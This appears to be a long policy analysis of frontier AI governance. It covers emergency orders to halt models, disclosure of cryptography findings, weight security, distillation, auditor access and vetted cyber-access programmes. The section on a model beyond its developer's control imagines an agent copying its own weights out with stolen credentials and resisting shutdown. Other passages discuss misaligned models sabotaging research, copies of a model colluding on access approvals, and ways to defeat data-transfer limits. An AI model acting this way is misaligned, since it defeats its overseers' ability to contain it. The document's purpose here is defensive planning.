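| EU AI Act | European Commission | The measure is necessary and appropriate |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Commerce Secretary | A serious and immediate danger, as the sponsors describe it |
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Commerce Secretary | A present or impending risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident |
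| Anthropic's draft | Federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | A foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading control |

Suppose the developer in the pump case blocks the tool but refuses to withdraw the model, and government experts doubt that the block will hold. Nobody has attacked a utility yet. Some of the experts think an attack would leave a town without water for a day. Others think it could contaminate the supply and seriously injure more than 50 people, and their estimates of the chance of this in the next month range from 2% to 20%.

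The European Commission would not have to decide how many people an attack would injure. It could first ask for stronger safeguards, then restrict the model if they failed. The developer would normally have at least ten working days to respond before the Commission acted, unless the matter was too urgent. The Commission's order would cover only the EU market, so an attacker elsewhere could still use the model against a European utility.

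Under the SAFE draft, the Secretary could plausibly call the danger serious but might not call a 2% chance in a month immediate. One Secretary might therefore stop the model the same day, while another might wait for an attack. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* criticized descriptions of the bill's November outline for not specifying what evidence would meet the bill's standard.

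Under the July FRONTIER text, the Secretary would have to find a material risk of more than 50 serious injuries, and the experts disagree about whether there is such a risk. However, the Secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination and settle the question later, so the bill would probably allow at least a temporary restriction.

Anthropic's draft would make an order hardest to obtain. According to *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026), the department would need to present a detailed case to a judge, who would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the independent evaluators. The judge would also have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft does not require the judge to consider the harm of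 leaving the model available. Because some estimates are as low as 2% and hospitals rely on the model, the judge would probably refuse the order.

A high threshold also leaves smaller harms without a remedy. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that FRONTIER would show the government many incidents but let it act only on large ones. Bot Mutiny cites Politico's reporting that none of the incidents AI companies disclosed over the summer appeared to have caused widespread deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. Because the thresholds concern future risk, an official could still argue that a small break-in shows the model is capable of a disastrous one. But a model that kept breaking into small companies might never meet the thresholds. For these cases, legislators could add a weaker power with a lower standard of proof, such as an order to block one tool for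 a week.

### Due process and delay

The June order is the best argument for requiring a judge's approval. The government did not publish it, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes, so outsiders could not check its reasons. LawAI, a legal research group, argues that even if the decision was right, the government improvised it from powers not designed for frontier AI and gave the company no due process. Officials who can halt a model at will can also use that power to punish a company they dislike, and Anthropic was already on a Pentagon blacklist, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

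Hashim thinks Anthropic's draft overcorrects. It would bar other federal agencies from suspending a model, and would also stop state legislatures and courts from doing so on grounds of catastrophic risk. He argues this could make a dangerous model harder to block than under existing law. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the language overriding state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it.

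A hearing before any order also takes time. If the chance of an attack is 0.5% each day, there is about a 5% chance that it happens before the judge rules in a ten-day hearing. At 3% a day, the chance is about 26%. If a model is already acting on its own inside other people's systems, even a one-day hearing may take too long.

The July FRONTIER text would let the government act first and justify its action afterwards. According to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the developer would get notice and a chance to fix the problem unless the risk was too imminent. A provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and expire after 90 days. The Secretary could renew it only with a new finding. Each order would have to list the conditions for lifting it. The developer could demand a fast hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the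 order, and could then go to court. Congress would receive a copy of every order.

This seems the better arrangement because it limits the damage from a mistake in either direction. ARI's *Frontier AI Framework* (2026) likewise proposes emergency orders with prompt judicial review. In September, Senate negotiators were reportedly considering a similar sequence, in which the government could block a model and the company could then challenge the decision in federal court (Stan, 2026, *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports*). But a company could lose most of its customers in 45 days and then win its case. A first order that lasted one week, and that only a judge could extend, would protect the public almost as quickly and do much less harm to a wrongly accused company.

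FRONTIER would also make its procedure the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Publishing the rules would itself be an improvement. The administration has been running what *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls a de facto licensing system for new models. Its framework was still unpublished in October, and outsiders could not tell which models it covered.

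### Strengthening the targets

Some responses leave the model alone and make its misuse less harmful. In the pump case, utilities could disconnect their controllers from the internet, install manual valves and practise running without computers. The developer could let the utilities use the model to find weaknesses before attackers do. These measures protect against misuse of any model, including a rival developer's or one whose weights are public, and against human attackers. But they are slow, and a small utility may not be able to afford them without government help.

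The lattice cryptography results of November 2026 needed this kind of response, because nobody can withdraw a mathematical discovery after publishing it. Lattice cryptography protects data with problems about grids of points in many dimensions, which cryptographers chose because they expect them to be hard even for quantum computers. On 30 November Anthropic published four papers of results that an internal Claude model had found. One describes a new attack, and the other three support the security of some lattice systems, according to The Record's *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026). The attack is a quantum algorithm for certain lattice problems with a regular structure. Its running time is quasi-polynomial, so it grows far more slowly than exponentially as the problem gets larger.

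The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, concluded in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack does not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA, the US standards for agreeing on secret keys and for digital signatures. The panel expected the attack to improve, but still advised organizations to keep moving to quantum-resistant cryptography. NIST, which sets the standards, said on 3 December in its *NIST Statement on Implications of Recent Research on Cryptographic Security* (2026) that it had assessed the results and remained confident in the standards.

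The panel's assessment dates from November, so its members had the results by the day of publication and had probably seen them earlier. As a result, a bank's security staff who read an alarming headline could find an expert judgement almost at once, and did not have to guess whether to abandon systems they had just installed. NIST responded publicly three days later.

Other discoveries concerned cryptography already in use and were still unpublished. Hashim and colleagues reported that the National Security Agency had urged "immediate" action to upgrade cryptography after disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that these discoveries were separate from the lattice papers, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* (2026). US officials saw no "immediate and widespread threat".

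In this case defenders received a warning before the public learned the method. They could start replacing old systems, while attackers learned only that some weakness existed. But an organization can't tell which of its systems are most exposed, so it has to trust the agencies' advice. Waiting for publication would be worse, because a spy can store encrypted messages now and read them once a method becomes available.

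### Planning for a model beyond its developer's control

Suppose an AI agent inside a developer's data centre starts copying the model's weights to servers it has rented with stolen credentials. The developer may have only minutes to respond, and the model may be working against the response.

O'Brien and colleagues recommend automatic triggers for failures that happen quickly. For example, a large unexpected data transfer could trigger a network disconnection before anyone sees an alert. They also want staff to be able to act manually, because an advanced model may evade the monitors. The staff on duty need authority to disconnect the machines without first calling the chief executive. They should stop the model without destroying it, since investigators will need to examine it.

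To prepare, engineers who normally write code, read logs and send messages through the company's own model need ways to do all of this without it. They also need a printed list of contacts at cloud providers, who can shut down rented servers that the developer doesn't control. Bureau of AI advises companies to record who can disable each important system, how long this takes and what else stops working, and then to rehearse the shutdown. A company that has never practised may discover during an emergency that the shutdown also disables its monitoring.

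Legislators have begun to propose such requirements. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill from July, would require leading developers to build the technical means to shut down, throttle or suspend their models, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), the Homeland Security Department could order developers to use these controls after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence. In November, California's governor published recommendations to combine a power to order an immediate shutdown with verified containment procedures. The governor-elect has promised to work on them with the legislature from January.

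If the rented servers were in Shanghai, no American agency could order them turned off. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). When the two presidents met again in November, Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

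One government could use such a channel to ask the other to shut down machines in its territory. It could also explain that an intrusion was an accident. If an American model broke into a Chinese hospital during a test, as Claude models broke into companies, Chinese officials might take it for a deliberate attack and retaliate. A denial alone would not convince them, because a government that had ordered the attack would deny it too. They would be more likely to believe a message that came within hours, identified the network addresses the model had used and offered logs they could check against their own.

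A warning also reveals to a rival that a company has lost control of a powerful model, and perhaps where to look for a copy. Officials will therefore be tempted to wait until they are certain. The two governments could reduce this temptation by agreeing in advance on a short first message that covers only the affected systems and the help needed, not the model itself.

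## Protecting model weights from theft and copying

A shutdown order works only on machines whose owners obey it. If a foreign intelligence service has copied a model's weights onto its own servers, the developer can withdraw the model from its customers, but the stolen copy keeps running. The withdrawal may help the thief, because defenders lose a tool that the thief still has.

Theft also undoes the other requirements. Auditors may have approved the model because of its filters and monitoring, but the thief runs it without either, and nobody will report what the stolen copy does. If a tester discovers a year later that the model can attack water utilities, the developer can warn the utilities but can't fix the copy.

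Running a stolen model is cheap compared with building one. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the US research institute RAND (2024) cited training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It put the cost of running such a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). The thief also needs to know the model's architecture, the structure the weights fit into, but may be able to infer it from the weights. By 2024, at least one leading model had leaked and could not be recovered, and RAND thought a second leak might also count as such a case.

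A stolen copy loses value as newer models overtake it. If a developer protects its weights for 18 months, the utilities may have finished their repairs by the time a thief succeeds.

### RAND's attackers and security levels

RAND drew on interviews with 32 experts, including national security officials and security staff at frontier AI companies, to estimate which kinds of attacker could carry out which kinds of theft. The researchers identified 38 distinct methods of attack, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the RAND report.

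RAND sorted attackers into five classes by their resources and skill, and defined five security levels to match. A developer at level 3, for example, should be able to withstand attackers in the third class and below.

| Security level | Attackers it should withstand | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | A student tries passwords from an old leak |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | A lone criminal sends fake login pages to staff at many companies |
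| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | A gang spends months inside the network, or an engineer copies files to sell |
| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable states | An intelligence service targets the company as one of many |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | The same service tampers with chips before delivery and recruits several employees |

The classes are points on a continuum, and even level 5 does not guarantee that weights are safe from theft. The levels are useful mainly because they give companies and governments a common vocabulary. When a company claims level 3, a regulator knows which attackers it expects to keep out, which is much more informative than a promise of "industry-leading security". Such claims are harder to test at the higher levels, because a developer can hire experts to imitate a criminal gang but not to try the unpublished methods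 of a foreign intelligence service.

### The main defences

The simplest defence is to let fewer people and machines reach the weights. Suppose each person with access has a 0.1% chance per year of stealing the weights or of losing control of their account to someone who does. With 500 people, the chance of at least one theft in a year is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 39%. With 20 people, it is about 2%. Anthropic reports that it has reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access, which the holder keeps all the time instead of requesting it for a particular task.

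Developers can also require two people to approve any access. If a thief needs two of those 20 people, the chance that at least two fail in the same year is only about 0.02%. This assumes that the failures are independent, but they may not be, since a spy who has bribed one engineer can ask which of the others has debts. Approvers may also start accepting colleagues' requests without reading them, and an attacker who controls the approval software doesn't need either person.

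Encryption makes a stolen hard drive useless to anyone without the key. But a chip normally has to decrypt the weights to compute with them, and an attacker can try to read them then. Protected hardware keeps the decrypted weights in a part of memory that even the machine's administrators can't read. Today's chips do this imperfectly. *Security Architecture*, by the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit writing a standard for level 5, notes that the protection in NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depends partly on the separate central processor. Manufacturers also don't design these protections to resist someone who can physically handle the chip, such as a technician in a rented data centre.

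Vetting screens insiders before they get access. A background check can reveal an old fraud conviction or an undisclosed tie to a foreign government, but it can't predict that someone will threaten the employee's family two years later. Checks therefore need to continue after hiring. They also exclude some honest people, especially those with relatives abroad, so it makes sense to reserve the strictest checks for the few employees who can access the weights.

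An AI agent can also be an insider. SL5 Task Force's *Threat Model* includes misaligned models that might sabotage research or copy themselves out of the data centre. The first version of the standard has no measures aimed specifically at them, although many defences against spies would also help. Two-party approval could fail badly if one copy of a model requests access and another approves it, because the same fault may affect both. A human should therefore be one of the two parties.

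### How quickly the weights can leave

The size of model weights makes them easier to protect. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* notes that nobody can memorize terabytes of numbers or pass them on in conversation. A developer can therefore slow a theft by limiting how much data can leave the data centre each second.

Copying 2 terabytes of model weights takes about 27 minutes at 10 gigabits (1.25 gigabytes) a second, but about 23 days at 1 megabyte a second. The slower transfer gives staff much more time to notice a theft before it is complete.

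| Case | Time for the weights to leave |
|---|---|
| 2 terabytes at 10 gigabits a second | 27 minutes |
| 2 terabytes at 1 megabyte a second | 23 days |
| Weights compressed to a quarter of their size, at 1 megabyte a second | 6 days |
| 100 machines, each allowed 1 megabyte a second | 5.6 hours |

The last two cases show how a thief could defeat a badly designed limit. The thief could make the file smaller by storing each weight less precisely, though this usually lowers the model's quality. The thief could also get around a limit on each machine by using many machines at once, so the limit has to apply to the whole facility.

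The limit on outgoing data can't be lower than the traffic customers need. If a data centre produces a million tokens a second, at about four bytes each, it must send out 4 megabytes a second. A thief who hid the weights in 1% of that traffic would need about 19 months to copy them, which is probably too long to be worthwhile, but one who could use all of it would need six days.

An employee could bypass the network by carrying out a hard drive, so data centres also need guards and searches. An attacker with stolen credentials may be able to use the model without copying it, as the contractors did with Mythos Preview. A slow transfer helps defenders only if someone is watching for it. The break-ins during Anthropic's tests went unnoticed for months, long enough for a 23-day transfer to finish several times.

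Research ideas are also much smaller than weights, and they are harder to contain because they are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories. According to attacksurfaceai's *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a hacker reportedly broke into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and obtained private information about its technology. A later RAND report defines five further security levels for the techniques and design know-how behind AI models.

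### What developers promise and what they have achieved

Signatories to the EU Code of Practice must state which attackers their security is meant to withstand. These must include insiders, outsiders who don't work for a state, and any other attackers they expect. The Code lists measures such as an inventory of every device that holds unreleased weights, encryption, and background checks on people who could access the weights. Signatories can substitute measures that work equally well. Their duty to protect the weights lasts until they publish or securely delete them.

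The June House draft would have required large developers' safety frameworks to cover the security of their model weights. It would also have required the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, to report on whether existing protections were sufficient, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan.

Anthropic has published more detail than the law requires. In May 2025, it introduced limits on outgoing data, two-party approval and other measures against attackers who don't work for a state. Its policy covered criminals, terrorists, corporate spies, ordinary employees and state-sponsored hackers who attack many targets. The policy excluded sophisticated insiders and insiders working for a state. *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, a post on the forum LessWrong, disputes that Anthropic achieved even this level of security, pointing to insiders and to the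 cloud companies whose machines it uses.

Outsiders can't easily settle that dispute. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report listed ten controls on its weights, but the public version omits caveats about six of them and doesn't identify which six, as ai.rud.is notes. The company acknowledged that it could not reliably stop sophisticated insiders or states using new chains of unknown software flaws, and said no other frontier developer could either.

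On 4 December the Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that security reviews had placed both OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3 (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Anthropic objected that RAND had carried out the assessments without access to its internal systems. This is a good reason to be unsure whether the company is slightly below or slightly above level 3. But it doesn't affect the main conclusion, that a determined state could probably steal the weights, because Anthropic concedes this in its own report.

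Anthropic also thinks the industry needs better security. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, version 3 of the company's safety policy includes RAND's security level 4 in its recommendations to the industry and says developers should guard against insiders, including the chief executive.

### Work on the highest level

RAND's levels have become the starting point for more detailed standards. At a workshop that NIST (2026) held in July, speakers presented a RAND standard for level 3, the SL5 Task Force's standard for level 5, and a framework from CAISI for data centre security. NIST has also released draft guidance on AI data centres. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, describes the draft as a threat and gap analysis with basic recommendations.

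The SL5 Task Force's *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) sets out 43 controls for reaching security level 5 by 2028 or 2029. It adapts NIST's general catalogue of security controls to AI. The first version concentrates on things that take years to arrange, such as buildings, hardware and trained staff. A company could install a new approval system in a month, but moving a data centre that is too close to a public road would take much longer.

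Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) want frontier developers to be able to adopt level 5 within six months of deciding to. A developer would build the facilities this requires now, and accept the daily inconvenience of level 5 only when its models became dangerous enough to justify it.

Level 5 may already be feasible for models that have finished training. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes a data centre that only runs such models, and says one could be built today with proven technology. The design divides the data centre into strictly separated parts, some of them connected by data diodes, devices that let information travel in only one direction. The operators would have to accept limited connectivity, fixed software and tight restrictions on who can enter. RAND recommends such centres for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, but acknowledges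 that the restrictions make them unsuitable for many other uses.

### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. A company might send a leading model 100,000 programming problems, save the answers and train its own model to produce similar ones. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

A company that distils a rival's model trains its own model on the rival's outputs, without obtaining the weights. Its model learns mainly what the company's questions covered and may be weaker in other areas, whereas someone who steals the weights gets the whole model at once. But distillation requires no break-in, because the company can collect the outputs as an ordinary customer. It can also transfer dangerous abilities without the original developer's safeguards.

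In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and the FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models, including Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, on an industrial scale (eSecurity Planet, *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, 2026). *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) describes the method as capturing a model's outputs and studying how it reasons before training another model.

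The Chinese reply is correct that distillation is a standard technique, and it is not illegal in itself. The American complaint is about whose outputs the companies used, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers from using outputs to build competing models.

Limits on outgoing data can't prevent distillation. Anthropic counts a distillation attempt as successful if someone collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and uses them to improve a model's performance in a high-risk area such as hacking or biology. If each transcript is 50 kilobytes, 10,000 of them total 500 megabytes, which would take about eight minutes to transfer at 1 megabyte per second.

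Anthropic makes its models' outputs less useful for training other models. It shows customers a summary of the model's reasoning, not the full text. On Fable 5, a smaller model also paraphrases much of what the main model writes between tool calls. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic tested these defences by training other models on the altered transcripts. Those models' gains in programming and hacking fell clearly, but the results for biology were mixed. Anthropic describes the defences as "not yet highly robust" against someone trying to get around them.

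A company can also buy conversations from people who used the model legitimately. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers this much harder to stop than direct collection, and reports that China has threatened countermeasures if the United States tries to constrain its models. Anthropic acknowledges that as stricter defences make it harder to copy a model through its answers, stealing the weights becomes more attractive.

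### Giving auditors access without copies

Showing only summaries of a model's reasoning hides its thinking from honest outside researchers as well as from competitors. The same conflict between security and outside scrutiny arises with other security measures. Every auditor with access is another person who could be bribed and whose laptop could be hacked, and METR had a key stolen in March 2026 even though it held no one's weights. But a developer could also cite security whenever an auditor asked for something embarrassing.

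Developers can avoid much of this conflict by matching access to the auditor's task. Someone who tests a model's behaviour needs to send prompts to it, including to a version without safeguards. Someone who checks the monitoring needs logs and interviews with staff. Even a researcher who studies a model's inner workings mostly needs measurements taken while it runs. None of them has to take the weights away. RAND similarly says that most ordinary use can go through interfaces designed to prevent copying.

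For example, an auditor could write a program that looks for signs of deception inside the model, then send the program to the developer. It would run on a sealed machine with the weights, and only the results would leave the machine. If the developer capped the results at 100 megabytes, they would be at most 1/20,000 the size of the weights.

The auditor would then depend on the developer's machines, and a developer that inspected every result could see what the auditor was investigating. An automatic check on the size and format of the results would reveal less to the developer. Anthropic's arrangement for METR staff, who use company hardware in its offices, also makes theft harder but leaves the company in control of the equipment. Government inspectors with security clearance could examine the equipment and decide disputes over access.

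Since August 2026, Anthropic has asked outside organizations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to run them in sealed environments. The only outside connection should be to the model, and the credentials for accessing the model should stay outside the environment, where the model can't take them. Testers should also have the model try to escape under close supervision before the real tests begin.

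The June House draft would have required developers to give auditors "sufficient access", but the summary doesn't define that term. Legislators could list the tasks an auditor must be able to perform and let the developer choose a secure way to allow each one. A developer that refused to allow a task would then have to explain why no secure method existed.

### The cost in speed

Security slows research down. An engineer who once copied a model to a test machine in minutes may now have to wait for two approvals, and a team can't try a new software library until someone has checked it. When Anthropic strengthened its defences in spring 2026, it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused most new features. By early summer, most teams had met the conditions for returning to their earlier work.

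Level 5 could be much more burdensome. Developers may want to train one model across several distant data centres, which would have to exchange huge amounts of data. The SL5 Task Force's *Open Questions* asks whether any long-distance connection can be secured against a state. If not, developers would have to carry the data between sites on physical media, which could make this kind of training impractical.

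A company may therefore argue that strong security would let less careful rivals overtake it. The argument has some merit when one company acts alone, but a theft can erase its whole lead. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer is 12 months ahead and has a 30% chance of losing its weights to a rival. Its expected lead is 0.7 × 12, or 8.4 months. If better security delays it by two months but cuts the chance of theft to 5%, its expected lead rises to 0.95 × 10, or 9.5 months. If the chance of theft had been only 10% to begin with, the developer would have done better without the added security, with an expected lead of 10.8 months.

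The calculation leaves out the people a thief might attack with the model. They bear much of the harm but have no say in the company's security budget, so companies will tend to spend too little even when they judge their own interests correctly. Faisal reports that Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, thinks the companies could do much more and should be required to. A common rule would also stop domestic rivals from gaining an advantage through careless security, though it would not bind foreign ones.

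Governments can reduce the cost as well. The think tank IFP proposes that the White House coordinate work on secure hardware, software, facilities, staff and security operations, with the aim of making level 5 available within two to three years. With shared standards, each company would not have to design its own defences. Developers could also reserve the tightest restrictions for their most dangerous models and let researchers work more freely on smaller ones.

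Preparing for level 5 now and switching it on later is probably the best compromise, but it depends on early warning. If a developer waits until a test shows that its model can attack water utilities, the weights could be protected for the next six months only by defences that a state can get through. The EU Code already requires developers to forecast when their models will reach the next capability tier. A developer could start moving to level 5 six months before the forecast date, or earlier if its past models reached tiers sooner than forecast.

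## Deciding who may use dangerous capabilities

A developer that has secured its weights still has to decide who may use the model on its own servers. A utility checking the software that runs its pumps and a criminal planning to attack them may send almost identical requests, so the developer has to consider who is asking as well as what they ask.

### From no outside use to downloadable weights

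The more widely a developer opens access, the more people can benefit, but the developer also gives up more of its ability to see, limit or reverse what happens.

| Access | Who can use the model | What the developer can see | What it can limit or reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| No outside use | Its own staff | Whatever it chooses to log | It can stop all use at once |
| Selected partners | Organizations it has invited | Usually prompts and answers, from customers it knows | It can cut off one partner without affecting others |
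| Verified users | Anyone who applies and passes a check | Usually prompts and answers, linked to a checked identity | It can remove a user, who will find it hard to return |
| General public, through a service | Anyone who opens an account | Prompts and answers, but often not who is behind them | It can filter requests and close accounts, but a banned user may open another |
| Downloadable weights | Anyone with suitable chips | Only what users make public | Nothing, for copies already downloaded |

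Reversal only affects future use. Closing an account doesn't take back an attack program that the model has already written.

A developer can offer the same model to different people with different safeguards. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 use the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. The public gets Fable, which has stricter safeguards, and vetted organizations get Mythos.

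A developer can also give users a model's results without giving them direct access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the riskiest behaviour occurs when users have direct access and can steer the model towards harm. Since August, business customers have been able to use a product called Claude Security, in which Mythos 5 scans their code and returns a list of flaws and suggested patches. They can't ask it for an attack program, but a list of flaws in widely used open-source code would also help an attacker, so the developer still needs to know who its customers are.

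### How a verified-access programme works

Suppose a hospital hires a firm of 12 testers to break into its network and report the weaknesses. The firm wants a model that will write exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to get into a system. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out what the firm would have to do to get access.

Vetting starts with an identity check. The firm gives its legal name, address and registration number, and the person applying shows a physical photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. This check reveals little about the applicant's intentions, but it makes it harder for a banned user to come back.

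The firm then has to prove its purpose. A recent public credit for finding a software flaw or a recognized testing accreditation would be enough. A smaller firm with neither can instead show a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with professional certificates, and a recent client reference or redacted test report.

Under the agreed limits, no more than 75 people may use this tier, and they may not destroy data on a large scale, knock services offline or cause physical damage. Approval at first covers only the firm's own systems, so the firm needs separate approval to work for the hospital. It must also attest that it has certain security controls, including background checks and logins that resist phishing. However, an attestation is only a promise, and a careless firm might not keep it.

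Anthropic normally keeps records of what approved users do, for 30 days in the case of Mythos models. If it sees activity that breaks its policies, it can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion. A rejected firm can reapply after seven days.

A lawful test of a hospital's network and a crime can look the same in logs, because the difference is whether the hospital gave permission. A programme could ask for the hospital's written permission, with a list of the network addresses it covers, and stop the model from contacting any others.

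Many customers use a model through a cloud company, which complicates the checks. Anthropic requires these customers to link their cloud account and prove that they administer it. Amazon's Bedrock service doesn't yet support human review of automated safety flags, so only organizations with an exemption from data retention can use the programme there.

Cloud companies could also check who rents their chips. If someone runs downloaded or stolen weights on rented machines, the cloud company may be the only business left that can ask who they are. These checks would miss people who own their chips or rent them in a country with laxer rules.

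### The programmes in December 2026

Anthropic first offered Mythos Preview to invited partners. *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced in April that the model would go to 11 other organizations, including Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced in June that about 150 more organizations in more than 15 countries would join. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency also received access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). In October, Anthropic opened applications for three tiers of access and moved the Glasswing partners into the highest.

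Daybreak is OpenAI's programme for defenders. In August, *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced two tiers, Blue for most defensive work and Red for advanced research. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes a verification programme for life scientists that the company developed with the US government. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* offers less restricted services to select institutions.

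| Programme | Who can apply | What they gain | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organizations and individuals | Malware analysis, incident response, checking whether flaws are real | Team and individual customers can't go higher |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organizations | Authorized break-in tests and exploit writing | 75 users |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organizations that test critical systems such as power grids | The highest-severity techniques | 25 users; the US government takes part in the review |
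| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals, companies and governments | Fewer refusals for defensive work on some models | GPT-6.2 keeps its standard safeguards |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organizations | Specialized cyber models, and fewer refusals on GPT-6.2 | Internal use only; GPT-6 Cyber needs separate approval |
| Anthropic, Life Sciences Verification Program | Life scientists | Mythos with safeguards designed for professional research | All other safeguards remain |
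| OpenAI, life science access | Select institutions with service agreements | Less restricted services | OpenAI considers their biosafety and security controls |

The tiers differ greatly in what they allow. OpenAI tested its models on a set of advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits together. The ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them, and the same model under Daybreak Blue completed 2.0%. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which only Red users get, completed 95.0%. Blue therefore allows only slightly more than ordinary access, though it is useful for everyday defence, and most of the danger comes from Red access.

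Even GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI had built for vetted researchers under the earlier programme, completed only 57.3% of the requests. Defenders had been facing high refusal rates from the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Getting access can also be slow; Anthropic aims to decide on Red Team applications within two weeks but says high demand is making decisions take longer.

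Life scientists have a lot to gain from access to these capabilities. Anthropic had Mythos 5.1 design proteins that bind to 12 chosen targets, an early step in developing many drugs. Nearly half the designs worked when outside laboratories tested them, compared with a typical success rate of 10 to 15%. The public version of the model sends questions about life-science research to Anthropic's Opus models instead.

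### Giving defenders access first

If developers expect a dangerous ability to spread, they can give defenders access to it before anyone else. In the inequality F + T + A < L, this means defenders start the repairs, A, during the lead time, L. This works if defenders can make real progress in the interval, the interval is long enough, and attackers don't gain access through the same programme.

Defenders have made progress. By June the first Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 severe flaws. Mythos Preview found one in the operating system OpenBSD that had gone unnoticed for 27 years, and the maintainers patched it. OpenAI used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine that an attacker could combine, and Google issued a fix. Anthropic says the bottleneck is now checking, disclosing and patching flaws rather than finding them.

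Suppose defenders have 10,000 flaws to repair and can repair 250 a week, which would take 40 weeks. If attackers get a similar model after 26 weeks, 3,500 flaws will still be open. If defenders double their speed, they will finish in 20 weeks. A better scanner would find more flaws but wouldn't speed up repairs. This invented example is too optimistic, because a patch protects no one until people install it, and a water utility may take months to update its pumps. Attackers can also study a patch to learn what it repairs.

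The length of the interval is harder to judge. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. In its cybersecurity action plan, OpenAI also thought such abilities were unlikely to stay with a few American laboratories for long. In August, four months after Glasswing began, OpenAI delayed Astra because the model had shown critical hacking abilities in safety tests.

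That didn't end the interval, because OpenAI held the model back, and the interval ends only when attackers can get the ability without working safeguards. Developers are also shortening part of it. By September Anthropic was letting the public use Fable 5.1 to find flaws, though not to write exploits. SecurityWeek reported similar limits on Opus 5, which may search source code for flaws but may not carry out break-in tests. A skilled criminal could use a public model to find a flaw and then write the exploit by hand. Defenders therefore had Mythos-level flaw-finding to themselves for about five months, and probably have longer for exploits.

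The claim that access doesn't leak is the weakest of the three. In spring 2026, around the time Anthropic was carefully choosing its partners, contractors reached Mythos Preview through a stray credential. Vetting partners could not have closed that route. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* acknowledges that its checks are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

As an access programme grows, some misuse becomes almost certain. If each member organization has a 0.2% chance per year of misusing its access or losing control of it, the chance of at least one case is about 10% with 50 members, 33% with 200 and 98% with 2,000. Anthropic thinks that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and software maintainers will eventually need the most advanced tools. At that size, noticing misuse within hours matters more than keeping out every bad applicant. Developers can at least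 shut off access that has leaked, which would not be possible if the model's weights had leaked.

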